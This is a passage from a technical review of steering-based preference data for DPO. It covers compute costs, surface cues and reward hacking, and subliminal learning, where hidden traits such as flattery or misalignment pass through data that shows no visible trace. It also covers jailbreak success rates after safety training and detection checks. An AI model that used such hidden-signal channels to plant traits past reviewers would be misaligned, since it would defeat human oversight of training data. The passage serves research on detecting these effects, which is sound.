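ICON²'s total may not cover the whole method. The 10.8 hours consist of 2.2 for extracting the directions and 8.6 for scoring "100k representations". But ICON² writes 1 million instructions and has to score them all to find the 100,000 it keeps. At that rate, scoring all 1 million would take 86 hours and raise the total from 72.4 hours to 149.8, or about $309, which is 14% more than ranking five samples.

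That may be too pessimistic. If that ranking covered 100,000 instructions, ArmoRM scored 500,000 responses in 7.2 hours, or about 0.05 seconds each. Scoring 100,000 instructions in 8.6 hours would take 0.31 seconds each, six times as long, even though the texts are shorter and the model is the same size. If the 8.6 hours covered a million instructions, each would take 0.03 seconds, which seems more plausible. So either the figure covers the whole million despite the wording, or the scoring code was slow and a developer could speed it up.

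The time needed to write the instructions is also uncertain. Generating two responses per instruction took 61.6 hours, or 30.8 for each set of 100,000 responses, while generating five took 123.8 hours, or 24.8 per set. At the lower rate, two sets would have taken about 12 hours less. The extra time could be the overhead of steering, although Chen and colleagues describe that overhead as slight, or it could include writing the instructions. If the table leaves out the writing time and an instruction is a tenth as long as a response, writing a million instructions would add about 25 hours.

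A developer who already has 100,000 suitable prompts doesn't need to write or filter any, and only has to score them to assign each one a criterion. The $149.1 then covers everything except choosing the steering strengths, which takes under one GPU hour and adds at most about $2. Chen and colleagues chose the strengths using ArmoRM, the same reward model that labelled pairs for the ranking baseline. The table leaves out the cost of training ArmoRM for both methods.

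Ranking could also use as little compute as ICON² by taking fewer samples. Sampling and scoring one response per instruction takes 26.2 GPU hours, so ICON²'s 72.4 hours would allow between two and three. When Xiao and colleagues took two samples instead of five, their fine-tuned Llama-3-8B fell from 16.6% to 10.7%. This is a better argument for steering than the percentages in the table, because with equal compute, steering would probably beat ranking by more than two points. Steering saves only about $120 for this model, but the saving would become important for a much larger model or a dataset of many millions of pairs.

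### A controlled test with reasoning traces

Vitenko's comparison of DPO on ordinary and steered reasoning traces is better controlled, since both datasets use the same maths questions and the same number of each type of pair. On the 1,000 new questions, steered pairs shortened Qwen3-8B's output only slightly more than ordinary pairs, and the difference was within the margin of error. On a separate set of 400 hard questions, ordinary pairs reduced the number of tokens by 7.7% and steered pairs by 9.7%, a difference just outside the margin of error. Accuracy fell by half a point or less in every case.

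Each pair in the steered dataset contains one steered and one unsteered trace, so the effect of steering on length does not cancel out. Of the 2,477 pairs in each dataset, 2,342 contrast a short correct trace with one at least 1.5 times as long. In the steered dataset, the steered model wrote the short trace and the unsteered model wrote the long one. Another 89 pairs contrast a correct steered trace with a wrong unsteered one. In the remaining 46, a correct unsteered trace is chosen over a wrong steered trace of equal or shorter length, to discourage the model from stopping too early.

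Nearly every pair therefore contained one steered solution, which should have widened the contrast. A likelier explanation is that selection had already produced enough contrast. Both datasets teach the model to prefer a short correct solution to a long one, and Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain point. The learning rate may also have put the steered pairs at a slight disadvantage, because Vitenko picked the rate that suited the ordinary pairs and used it for both.

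For each of 6,588 questions, the model wrote four ordinary traces and four steered ones. Vitenko checked the traces against the known answers, took the shortest correct one and looked for a suitable one to reject. Steering changed the pool of candidates, but the pairs were still made by selecting from that pool, so the experiment does not test single-pass generation. It is best read as evidence that steering adds little when a developer can already sample several responses and check them.

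The results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B are a little more favourable. The table covers MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style problems. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, while full fine-tuning changes all the original weights.

| DPO pairs | Training | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | LoRA | 23.8% | −1.5 |
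| Steered | LoRA | 18.9% | +0.8 |
| Ordinary | Full | 25.3% | −1.0 |
| Steered | Full | 18.1% | −0.1 |

Training on steered pairs shortened the model's answers less than training on repeatedly sampled pairs, but left accuracy 1 to 2 points higher. The pattern was the same on a second test set. Which method is better depends on how much a developer values shorter answers. Each result comes from one training run, so a one-point difference in accuracy could easily disappear in another run.

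Collecting the data did take fewer tokens with steering. In a separate test on 400 questions, Vitenko had a model write two steered traces for each question, then two ordinary ones only if both steered traces were wrong. This took 29.5% fewer tokens per accepted example than using ordinary traces throughout, and 99.75% of the questions still yielded a correct trace. The reduction comes from steering that makes text shorter, so it wouldn't carry over to steering for honesty or helpfulness.

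### Leaving the steering on

If a steering vector improves a model's responses, a developer might leave it on and skip DPO. Chen and colleagues report no AlpacaEval 2 score for their fine-tuned models with positive steering and without DPO, so their results don't show whether training on steered pairs works better than steering alone.

Vitenko compares a steered model with a model trained on its output, though the training used imitation instead of DPO. The steered Qwen3-8B lost 0.02 points of accuracy on the 1,000 new questions and 0.31 on the hard ones. The copy trained to imitate the steered model's shortest correct traces lost 0.85 and 1.44. The two ran on different software, and each loss is measured against an unsteered model on the same software. Training seems to have kept most of the brevity but lowered accuracy, although using only the shortest traces may have caused part of that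 drop.

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, directly compare steering a model during generation with training it by DPO. Their method, PaLRS, takes 100 existing preference pairs, averages the model's activations over the chosen responses and over the rejected ones, and subtracts the rejected average from the chosen average. It scales this difference to the length of the average chosen activation, then adds 0.2 to 0.8 times the scaled vector at one layer for every token the model generates.

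The tests of PaLRS covered five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A steering vector computed from mathematics preference pairs raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2 to 10 points, with Llama 8B going from 72% to 82%. A vector from coding pairs raised scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by a similar amount. Scores on five tests of other abilities mostly changed little, but the mathematics vector lowered them by about 3% on average for Llama 3B.

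PaLRS matched or beat the best result from training the same models with DPO and SimPO on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. It did so on both tasks with every model, by up to 29% in relative terms. Making the mathematics vector for Llama 8B took about 25 seconds, while DPO took 2,444 seconds.

The comparison is less even than it looks because DPO may have made too few updates to change the models much. With 10,000 pairs in batches of 256, it makes only about 39 updates, and with 100 pairs it makes about 10. Chen and colleagues' training runs, at a similar learning rate, made about 766.

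PaLRS, meanwhile, benefited from a search over settings. For each model and task, La Cava and Tagarelli report the best combination of layer, token position, strength and random seed, where the seed decides which 100 pairs to use. They suggest that practitioners tune the strength on held-out data, but don't describe doing so for these results. They also tested on small subsets of the benchmarks, so a setting could score well by luck. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 75% right has a standard error of about 4 points. If 20 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would, on average, be about 8 points above their true accuracy. The actual effect is probably smaller, because errors on the same questions are unlikely to be independent, but most of the reported gains are no more than 8 points. The 25 seconds also appears to cover making one vector, not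 the search for the best one.

*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) offers a more cautious comparison. The method chooses what to steer separately for each prompt, using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. DSPA uses existing preference pairs to map the features of a prompt to the response features that are more common in chosen or in rejected responses. For a new prompt, it looks up the 16 response features most associated with rejection and turns each one down whenever it is active.

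The table shows scores averaged over three sets of generated answers. MT-Bench scores are out of 10. The AlpacaEval scores are percentages and are not comparable with those above because a different model judged them. "Full" means about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

| Model | Method | MT-Bench, full | AlpacaEval, full | MT-Bench, 250 pairs | AlpacaEval, 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | No steering or DPO | 3.91 | 17.5 | – | – |
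| | DPO | 4.36 | 15.8 | 3.91 | 15.4 |
| | DSPA | 4.39 | 19.3 | 3.95 | 16.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No steering or DPO | 4.39 | 21.1 | – | – |
| | DPO | 5.05 | 17.4 | 4.10 | 16.5 |
| | DSPA | 5.02 | 20.0 | 4.82 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | No steering or DPO | 4.12 | 13.5 | – | – |
| | DPO | 5.52 | 24.6 | 4.34 | 16.8 |
| | DSPA | 4.86 | 17.8 | 4.69 | 18.2 |

With the full dataset, DSPA and DPO were about level on MT-Bench for the two Gemma models, and DPO was well ahead on both benchmarks for Qwen3-8B. With only 250 pairs, DSPA did better than DPO for every model on both benchmarks, though by very little on MT-Bench for Gemma-2-2B. This makes sense because DSPA only estimates averages from the pairs, while DPO has to change the model's weights. DSPA's advantage on AlpacaEval for the Gemma models with the full dataset is harder to interpret. DPO lowered both models' scores on that benchmark, which suggests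 poor settings, and Wedgwood and colleagues say they tuned DPO only lightly.

Using a single direction for every prompt, extracted in the manner of Zou and colleagues, scored below DSPA on both benchmarks for all three models when it used the full data. Steering a fixed set of autoencoder features did worse still, with both scores below the unsteered model's. ICON² benefited from using several criteria, which also suggests that a single direction works less well, although the instructions changed too. A plain instruction at the start of the prompt usually did worse than DSPA, but on AlpacaEval with Gemma-2-9B it did better (22.5% against 20.0%).

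DSPA takes much less compute to set up than DPO. DPO on Qwen3-8B took nearly 12 hours on four GPUs, while building the map for DSPA took about a fifteenth of that time on one GPU, or roughly one-sixtieth of the GPU time. But DSPA also requires good sparse autoencoders, which exist for only some model families. For Gemma-2-9B, DSPA worked considerably better after the researchers trained the autoencoders further on dialogue data. Unlike a model trained with DPO, a steered model also needs software that can change its activations whenever it runs.

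Because DSPA edits individual features, Wedgwood and colleagues could examine what it was changing. They had a language model categorize the 50 response features most associated with chosen responses and the 50 most associated with rejected ones. It classed 62 of the 100 as managing the conversation, such as polite openings, filler phrases and requests for clarification, and only 12 as being about a topic. Among 50 random features, it classed 15 as managing the conversation and 18 as being about a topic. No one has systematically checked these labels by hand, but they suggest that much of the difference between chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback is in their manner.

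## Whether a constructed pair teaches quality or a surface difference

Differences in manner can enter preference data through the judge, or directly when a developer generates the two responses under different conditions. Chen and colleagues describe how opposing system prompts could introduce such differences. A model told to be helpful may keep writing "I'm happy to help!", while the same model told to be unhelpful may be curt. Training uses the responses without the system prompts, so the polite phrase would predict the label in nearly every pair, and it would be much easier to learn than what makes an answer good.

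Sampling both responses under the same settings avoids this problem because the judge labels them only afterwards. The judge's biases can still affect the labels, as they do with length, and may involve features that a reader wouldn't notice.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) showed that preference pairs made of number lists can change how much a model prefers an animal. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five continuations of each list. A second copy, whose system prompt said it loved cats, judged them. The chosen continuation was the one whose probability rose most under this prompt compared with a neutral prompt, and the rejected continuation was the one whose probability rose least. After DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs, the first copy's preference for cats in multiple-choice questions was 5.5 points above that of a control model. With the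 labels reversed, it was 7.9 points below. The effect was larger for lions and weakest for pandas.

The setting is artificial, because the judge compared probabilities instead of judging quality and had the same weights as the model in training. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result with real preference data, using a method called logit-linear selection. The method scores existing pairs by how much a target system prompt raises a model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one, and keeps the high-scoring pairs. DPO on pairs selected this way from the public Tulu 2.5 data made several models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on random pairs did. Selection is therefore less exposed to unwanted cues than opposing prompts are, but it can still pick them up.

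### Opposing prompts compared with steering

To test whether constructed pairs teach quality or a surface difference, Chen and colleagues trained the same two models on steered pairs and on pairs written under opposing system prompts. During training they tracked "reward accuracy", the share of pairs in which the log-probability ratio is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. This measures how well the policy model has learned to tell the two responses apart, and it involves no separate reward model. The table gives reward accuracy at five points in training and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 afterwards, all in percent.

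| Model and source of pairs | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 300 | Step 600 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, steering | 56 | 68 | 75 | 83 | 86 | 16.07 |
| Llama-3-8B, opposing prompts | 87 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 5.90 |
| Qwen2-7B, steering | 54 | 71 | 76 | 81 | 85 | 17.24 |
| Qwen2-7B, opposing prompts | 83 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 9.75 |

Before DPO the win rates were 5.59% for Llama-3-8B and 9.95% for Qwen2-7B, so training on the prompted pairs barely changed them. The gaps between the two sources, 10 and 7.5 points, are far too large to be sampling error, even though the steering scores come from the weaker form of ICON², which uses only the "general" criterion.

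The prompted pairs were very easy to separate. Llama-3-8B ordered 87% of them correctly by step 50. If both runs used the standard settings, it had seen only 6,400 pairs by then, and the learning rate was still rising to its peak. Chen and colleagues regard such a fast rise towards 100% as a sign of reward hacking, in which the model uses a superficial cue to predict the label.

### What fast separation can and cannot show

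A surface cue would produce this pattern, but so would a large and obvious difference in quality. The negative "general" prompt in ICON² tells the model that it is "a bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant" and should share false information when necessary. If the model obeyed, a perfect judge of quality would also put 99% of the pairs in the right order. Chen and colleagues don't state which prompts they used for this comparison, and they show neither sample responses nor reward-model scores for the prompted pairs, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

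The unchanged win rate is weak evidence against the surface-cue explanation, because a model that had learned to add polite phrases or write longer answers would probably have had a higher or lower win rate. The result suggests that the model learned very little that affects its ordinary answers. This could happen if the rejected responses were so bad that the model would never have written them anyway, which is the weakness Xiang and colleagues saw in prompts of this kind.

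The DPO loss would make this problem worse. Suppose training makes each token of a 200-token rejected response 14% less likely and leaves the chosen response unchanged. The gap between the log-probability ratios is then about 30, and with β = 0.1 the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to σ(−3), or about 0.05. The pair then provides little further training signal, even though the model has learned only to avoid text that it didn't write.

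A surface cue and an excessive contrast need different remedies. A developer would remove the cue, but would reduce the contrast by writing a milder bad prompt. Chen and colleagues similarly limited the contrast in steering by choosing a weak negative strength, partly because a very large reward gap might make the two responses trivial to distinguish and lead to reward hacking. They describe no such adjustment for the prompts, so the experiment compares a carefully chosen steering strength with a single prompt contrast that may be excessive.

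Steering probably also introduces the same cues as the prompts, because the steering directions are differences between activations under those same opposing prompts. If "You are a helpful assistant" makes a model more polite on every instruction, all the differences will include politeness, and the extraction is designed to keep what they share. Steering may weaken the cue, but the method has no step that removes it.

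### Prompted pairs that worked

Xiang and colleagues got much better results from opposing instructions, which raised the win rates of their two fine-tuned models by about 9 and 18 points even without their extra training step. Their models started from a higher level, which may account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that a language model wrote a new pair of principles for each request, whereas RLCD and Chen and colleagues used fixed wording. A fixed pair of prompts can leave the same incidental cues in every response. When the principles vary, one bad response may ignore the question while another gives no reasons, so these cues should partly cancel.

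Xiang and colleagues also trained reward models on their pairs, which tests more directly what the pairs teach. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs from other sources in which the better response is known. A cue peculiar to opposing principles would help little there. The reward model trained only on pairs from opposing principles scored 78.9, almost level with the 79.5 from UltraFeedback's annotated pairs. On the "Chat Hard" subset, where the better response is less obvious, the scores were only 59.9 and 61.8, against 50 for guessing. Adding the prompted pairs to a stronger annotated dataset lowered the overall score from 84.5 to 83.5, while adding UltraFeedback raised it to 85.1. The prompted pairs therefore seem to contain information about quality, though apparently less than annotated ones.

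The pairs may also have taught the models to write longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate alongside the length-corrected one, and a raw rate well above the corrected rate usually means that a model writes long answers. Before training, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had a raw rate of 17.2% and a corrected rate of 19.5%. After training on opposing principles, its raw rate was 43.7% and its corrected rate was 34.7%. The model improved even after the correction, but much of the raw gain probably came from longer answers. For the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the raw rate stayed about 5.5 points below the corrected one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it went from 6.9 points below to 1.9 points above, which also suggests longer answers, but that model's starting scores may be a copying error.

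By the same measure, ICON² doesn't appear to have taught its models to exploit length, the most familiar surface cue in preference data. Both models' raw win rates were below their length-corrected ones (16.4% against 23.2% for Llama-3-8B, and 12.7% against 20.0% for Qwen2-7B). The chosen and rejected responses may still have differed in length, because steering can change it, as Vitenko's did by design. Chen and colleagues don't report those lengths.

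### Separability and safety

The clearest evidence that easily separated pairs can do harm comes from safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built pairs for 10,000 safety prompts in several ways and used them to train six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One version always used GPT-4o's response as the chosen one and the trained model's own response as the rejected one. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary between two groups, separated the chosen and rejected responses almost perfectly. When a reward model instead picked the best and worst of the trained model's own samples, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped.

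The researchers then tried to make the trained models comply with harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, so lower is safer. The middle column gives the results of training on pairs that a reward model picked from the responses of 11 models.

| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own response rejected | Selected from 11 models | Selected from own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
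| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 52 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 66 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 39 | 29 |

On general benchmarks, the source of the pairs made almost no difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned GPT-4o's style instead of safety. But all six models had already had some safety training, and the version with GPT-4o labeled their responses as rejected even when they correctly refused a request. DPO would then make the model's own way of refusing less likely. The middle column avoids this flaw because a reward model chose the labels, and most of the harm disappears. With only 100 test prompts, the remaining gap between the last two columns could be due to chance for at least three of the six models.

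Bad labels may therefore explain much of what the study attributes to surface cues. Steered pairs could have the same problem if nobody checks their labels.

Separability is not always a bad sign. Across all their datasets, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that moderately separable pairs produced the safest models. When a classifier can hardly tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones, the pairs may contain little to learn. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) finds that the activations of chosen and rejected responses also differ in ordinary preference datasets. Their averages were 2.6 to 3.75 standard deviations apart, and the gap vanished when the researchers shuffled the labels. A reward accuracy of 99% by step 150 is a good reason to inspect a dataset, but it doesn't show what the model has learned.

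### Signals that readers cannot see

A careful reader could find the cues discussed so far, but research on subliminal learning suggests that text from a steered model can also carry a trait with no visible trace. In the experiments, a "teacher" model with some trait writes text on an unrelated subject, and a "student" copy of the original model picks up the trait when trained to imitate that text.

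Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, compared steered and prompted teachers, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

1. They gave each teacher a liking for one animal. Prompted teachers had a system prompt such as "You absolutely love owls." For steered teachers, they took the activation for "Tell me about owls", subtracted the average over 55 animals, and added the result at one layer throughout generation.
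2. Each teacher continued short lists of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe discarded anything that was not a plain list of whole numbers below 1,000, and kept 30,000 lists per teacher.
3. They trained a student on those lists with LoRA, then asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

Students trained on number lists from either a steered or a prompted teacher came to prefer the teacher's animal. Gemma seemed slightly more susceptible to steered lists, while Llama named the target animal almost every time after training on prompted ones. The lists contained only numbers, so the students must have picked up the preference from small statistical shifts in which numbers the teacher wrote.

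Training also changed the activations of steered teachers' students in nearly the same direction as the teacher's steering vector, most strongly at the layer where Hadley and Gultepe had applied it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such match. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, find instead that a system prompt acts much like a steering vector and that students of prompted teachers learn that vector too. The disagreement may come partly from how each group measured the vector. Blank and colleagues took it from the system prompt itself, whereas Hadley and Gultepe took it from separate questions about animals. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hadley and Gultepe also tried to learn a vector directly from the prompted lists and failed.

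Both groups found that students copy steered teachers, and this is the finding that matters for ICON². Blank and colleagues found that students learned even random vectors, although these had no meaningful effect on behaviour. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that text from a steered teacher passed on a bias more reliably than text from a prompted one in all four models they tested. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student generally shifted in the opposite direction.

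### What this implies for steered pairs

Because ICON² steers the two responses in opposite directions and DPO favours one over the other, any hidden signals in them should push the model the same way. These signals could be very faint. Suppose "big" and "large" fit equally well somewhere in each response, and steering towards honesty raises the probability of "large" from 50% to 51%, while steering away lowers it to 49.5%. No reader would notice, but over 98,000 pairs, "large" would appear in about 1,470 more chosen responses than rejected ones, more than six times the standard error of that difference. If the model's weights happen to link this word choice with the honesty direction, learning one can also teach the model some of the other.

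This would mostly be harmless or even useful. If the direction represents honesty, a student that absorbs it becomes more honest, which is the purpose of the training. But the student could also absorb whatever else the direction contains. The positive "general" prompt asks for responses that are "agreeable" and "positive" as well as truthful, so its direction might include a tendency to flatter the user. The student could then absorb some of that tendency from pairs in which neither response flatters anyone.

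It is unknown whether this happens in practice, because the experiments differ from ICON² in important ways. The students imitated their teachers' text instead of training with DPO, and the vectors represented a single narrow bias, whereas ICON² mixes four broad directions. Most students also trained with LoRA, while Chen and colleagues changed all the weights. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights, students learned steering vectors less consistently and did not acquire hidden traits at all. However, Morgulis and Hewitt transferred hidden traits with full training, using vectors optimized to produce the bias.

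ICON² also meets two other conditions that favour transfer. Transfer works best when teacher and student start from the same weights, as they do in ICON², where the policy model writes its own training data. The dataset is also large enough. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. These conditions don't make prompting safer than steering, because prompted teachers also passed on hidden traits.

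### Checks on the data

The easiest check is to compare the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, then drop or rebalance pairs until the lengths match. This removes only length as a cue. When Wang, Chen and colleagues tried it on pairs that set human-chosen responses against a model's own, the success rate of attacks went from 51% to 49%. The rate was 60% after cleaning up formatting and 53% after matching the responses for relevance. With 100 test prompts, none of these is clearly different from 51%.

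A developer could check for many surface cues at once by training a classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses using only simple features, such as length, punctuation and common phrases, without the prompt. High accuracy would mean that DPO can also learn to prefer the chosen responses without learning anything about quality. Simple features partly separate ordinary preference data too, so the result needs a baseline, such as the accuracy on pairs ranked from plain samples for the same prompts.

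ICON² also produces pairs that could help separate quality from the effects of steering. In about one pair in 15, or over 6,000 pairs in the full dataset, the reward model prefers the negatively steered response. A developer could hold these pairs out of training and check which response the trained model favours. If it favours the positively steered response as often as it does in ordinary pairs, it has probably learned to recognise the effects of steering. If it often favours the negatively steered one, it has learned something closer to what the reward model measures. Chen and colleagues do not report results for these pairs separately.

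To test the pairs against actual preferences, people would pick the better response in each pair, seeing the two in random order and without knowing how the model wrote them. Xiang and colleagues ran an automated version on 200 requests, with GPT-4 judging each pair in both orders. Two hundred pairs are enough to estimate the share of correct labels to within about 7 percentage points. Blind labels reveal mislabelled pairs but not hidden signals. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can acquire a bias from data that shows little or no trace of it to a human reader or a language-model judge.

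Finding hidden signals requires using a model. SALVE, the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searches for a system prompt that minimizes the DPO loss on a dataset. That prompt describes a trait that would explain the labels, and SALVE exposed traits in the pairs from logit-linear selection. Hadley and Gultepe instead averaged the original model's gradients over steered text and found that the average pointed partly towards the steering vector. The match was clear for Gemma, weaker for Llama and absent for text from prompted teachers. This method also helps only a developer who already has a list of suspect directions to compare with the average.

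With steered pairs, a developer can check for unwanted side effects before generating any data. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found that the traits students acquired were largely those produced by steering the original model with the same vector. A developer could therefore apply the "general" direction and ask the model questions unrelated to the dataset, such as whether a user's poor business plan is any good. If steering makes the answers more flattering, a model trained on the pairs may become more flattering too, even if no single pair shows flattery.

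## How steering affects the quality of the responses

A steered response can show the intended trait and still be bad. It may ramble, repeat itself or contradict its opening. If it is the chosen response in a pair, DPO makes such text more likely. The risk depends heavily on the steering strength.

### Why a small push can help and a large one does harm

Steering adds the same vector to every token's activation, regardless of what the activation represents. Llama and similar models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it, so adding the vector weakens the signal that carries information about the text. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation and a tenth as long, the original signal keeps 99.5% of its strength. It keeps 71% if the vector is as long as the activation, and 20% if the vector is five times as long. The later layers also weren't trained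 on activations far outside the ordinary range.

Weak steering mainly changes close choices between plausible tokens, such as whether to admit uncertainty, and leaves clear-cut ones, such as how to finish a half-written word, unchanged. Stronger steering starts to change the clear-cut choices too, and each wrong token becomes part of the context for everything after it.

### How ICON² sets its strengths

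Chen and colleagues measured the effect using 20,000 instructions. They generated responses at six strengths in each direction and scored them with ArmoRM, the reward model from their ranking baseline. The last column shows how often the chosen response, always steered at 0.1, scored higher than a rejected response steered at the negative strength in that row.

| Strength (+ or −) | Mean reward, positive | Mean reward, negative | Chosen scores higher |
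|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.435 | 17.229 | 87.2% |
| 0.03 | 17.483 | 17.188 | 89.8% |
| 0.05 | 17.511 | 17.162 | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 17.624 | 16.213 | 94.8% |
| 0.3 | 17.021 | 15.210 | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 16.742 | 14.445 | 99.8% |

Positive steering raises the mean reward up to a strength of 0.1, but by 0.3 the reward is lower than at 0.01. Negative steering lowers the reward throughout, and it drops suddenly by almost a point between −0.05 and −0.1. The share of correctly ordered pairs hardly changes between those two strengths. If every response had lost a point, most of the pairs still in the wrong order would probably have switched to the right order, so it seems more likely that some responses became very bad while others stayed much the same.

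For the chosen response, Chen and colleagues use the strength with the highest mean reward, 0.1. For the rejected response, they use the strength with the highest mean reward among those where the chosen response scores higher in more than 90% of pairs. This gives −0.05, since −0.03 reaches only 89.8%. A strength of −0.5 would make almost every label correct, but it would also widen the average reward gap from 0.46 to 3.18 points, and they want to avoid pairs that are trivially easy to tell apart.

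The reward model's preferences thus determine which strength counts as best, and an average score doesn't show which individual responses failed.

The mean rewards at steering strengths of 0.01 and −0.01 differ by 0.206, which is more than the increase from 0.01 to 0.1. They should nearly match, because the model is almost unsteered at both strengths. With 20,000 responses on each side, chance is not a plausible explanation. Either the effect is very steep near zero or something besides the sign differed between the two runs. The table has no unsteered row, so it doesn't show how much positive steering improves on the model's ordinary responses.

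Chen and colleagues claim that 100 instructions are enough for tuning. They drew 100 random instructions 100 times and report that the share of correctly ordered pairs varied with a standard deviation of about 0.001. This is oddly small, because random draws of that size should give about 0.03. With a standard deviation of 0.03, a true share of 89.8% would pass the 90% threshold in roughly 40% of draws, and the rule would pick −0.03 or an even weaker strength. This may matter little in practice, because mean rewards are similar between −0.01 and −0.05.

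Chen and colleagues also compared steering at three ranges of layers by training Llama-3-8B on the data from each. Layers 10 to 20 gave better results on AlpacaEval 2 than layers 2 to 12 or 20 to 30, at every strength and in both directions. Steering at layers 10 to 20 also gave the highest rewards, so a developer could choose the layers by reward, without any DPO runs. They made these comparisons only on Llama-3-8B but used the same strengths for Qwen2-7B, whose activations may be on a different scale.

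### A bad response has no replacement

Suppose 5% of a model's responses are obviously broken. With five samples per prompt and a competent judge, a broken response is chosen only if all five are broken, which happens about once in 3.2 million prompts. Single-pass generation produces only one candidate for the chosen response and one for the rejected response, so 5% of the chosen responses would be broken, or 4,900 of the 98,000 in ICON²'s training set. The true rate is unknown because Chen and colleagues report no separate measure of coherence for the steered responses.

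A developer could fix this by scoring each chosen response and generating a new one whenever the score is too low. At a failure rate of 5%, this would take about 5% more generations for the chosen responses. If ArmoRM needs about 0.05 seconds per response, as the compute figures suggest, scoring all 98,000 would take 1.4 GPU hours. The retries need random sampling instead of greedy decoding.

### How often the push goes the wrong way

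Even at a well-chosen strength, a vector may have the intended effect on one prompt and the opposite effect on another. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this with 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun computed a vector for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 250 examples, applied it to 500 others, and measured how far it shifted the model's relative preference between the two answers.

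On average, the vectors moved the model towards the intended trait, but on 29% to 43% of the test questions they moved it away, depending on the style of prompt used to extract them. For individual datasets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%, and 50% is no better than chance.

Braun found that a steering vector was more reliable when the differences it averages pointed in similar directions. Differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel, which makes their average shorter. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long. If the differences are similar in length, these ratios correspond to average cosine similarities to the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two answers overlapped less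 along the vector. A developer can measure the agreement in direction and the overlap before generating any data, and drop or redefine a criterion that does badly.

Braun tried seven kinds of extraction prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but none solved the problem of unreliable steering, and none was clearly best. Prompts with instructions gave very stable vectors. For most datasets, ten examples were enough to reach a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500, yet these vectors were no more reliable. ICON² also extracts its directions from instructions, so the near-perfect similarities between its directions are weak evidence that they work on every prompt.

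Braun's failure rates don't apply directly to ICON² because they count any shift in the wrong direction, however small, in the probability of a single answer token. By ArmoRM's scores, only 6.5% of ICON²'s pairs are in the wrong order. But a response can score higher overall while being less honest, and ICON² would still use it as the chosen response for an instruction assigned to honesty.

Some failures may come from steering at the wrong layer for a particular prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tried steering at every layer for each prompt in 13 similar datasets. They measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength. Using the best layer for each prompt instead of the best fixed layer increased this slope by 55% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed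 one in the Llama model and 6.5 layers away in the Qwen model.

Those gains are an upper limit, because finding the best layer this way requires knowing the target answer. In practice, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which steering had the intended effect. For truthfulness and safety, the researchers compared the probabilities of whole written answers instead of single tokens.

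| Test | Model | Fixed layer | Predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice questions | Llama-2-7B | 75.4 | 84.6 |
| Two-choice questions | Qwen-1.5-14B | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| Truthfulness | Llama-2-7B | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen-1.5-14B | 62.3 | 66.6 |
| Safety | Llama-2-7B | 47.7 | 55.9 |
| Safety | Qwen-1.5-14B | 66.7 | 69.0 |

Predicting the layer helped in every row of the table. For written answers, the gains were small and all four pairs of confidence intervals overlap. Steering still had the wrong effect on at least about a third of those prompts. On two-choice questions, a method that computes a new vector for each prompt did better, reaching 91.8% for both models when combined with the predicted layer. ICON² steers at eleven layers at once, which may make it less sensitive to the choice of layer.

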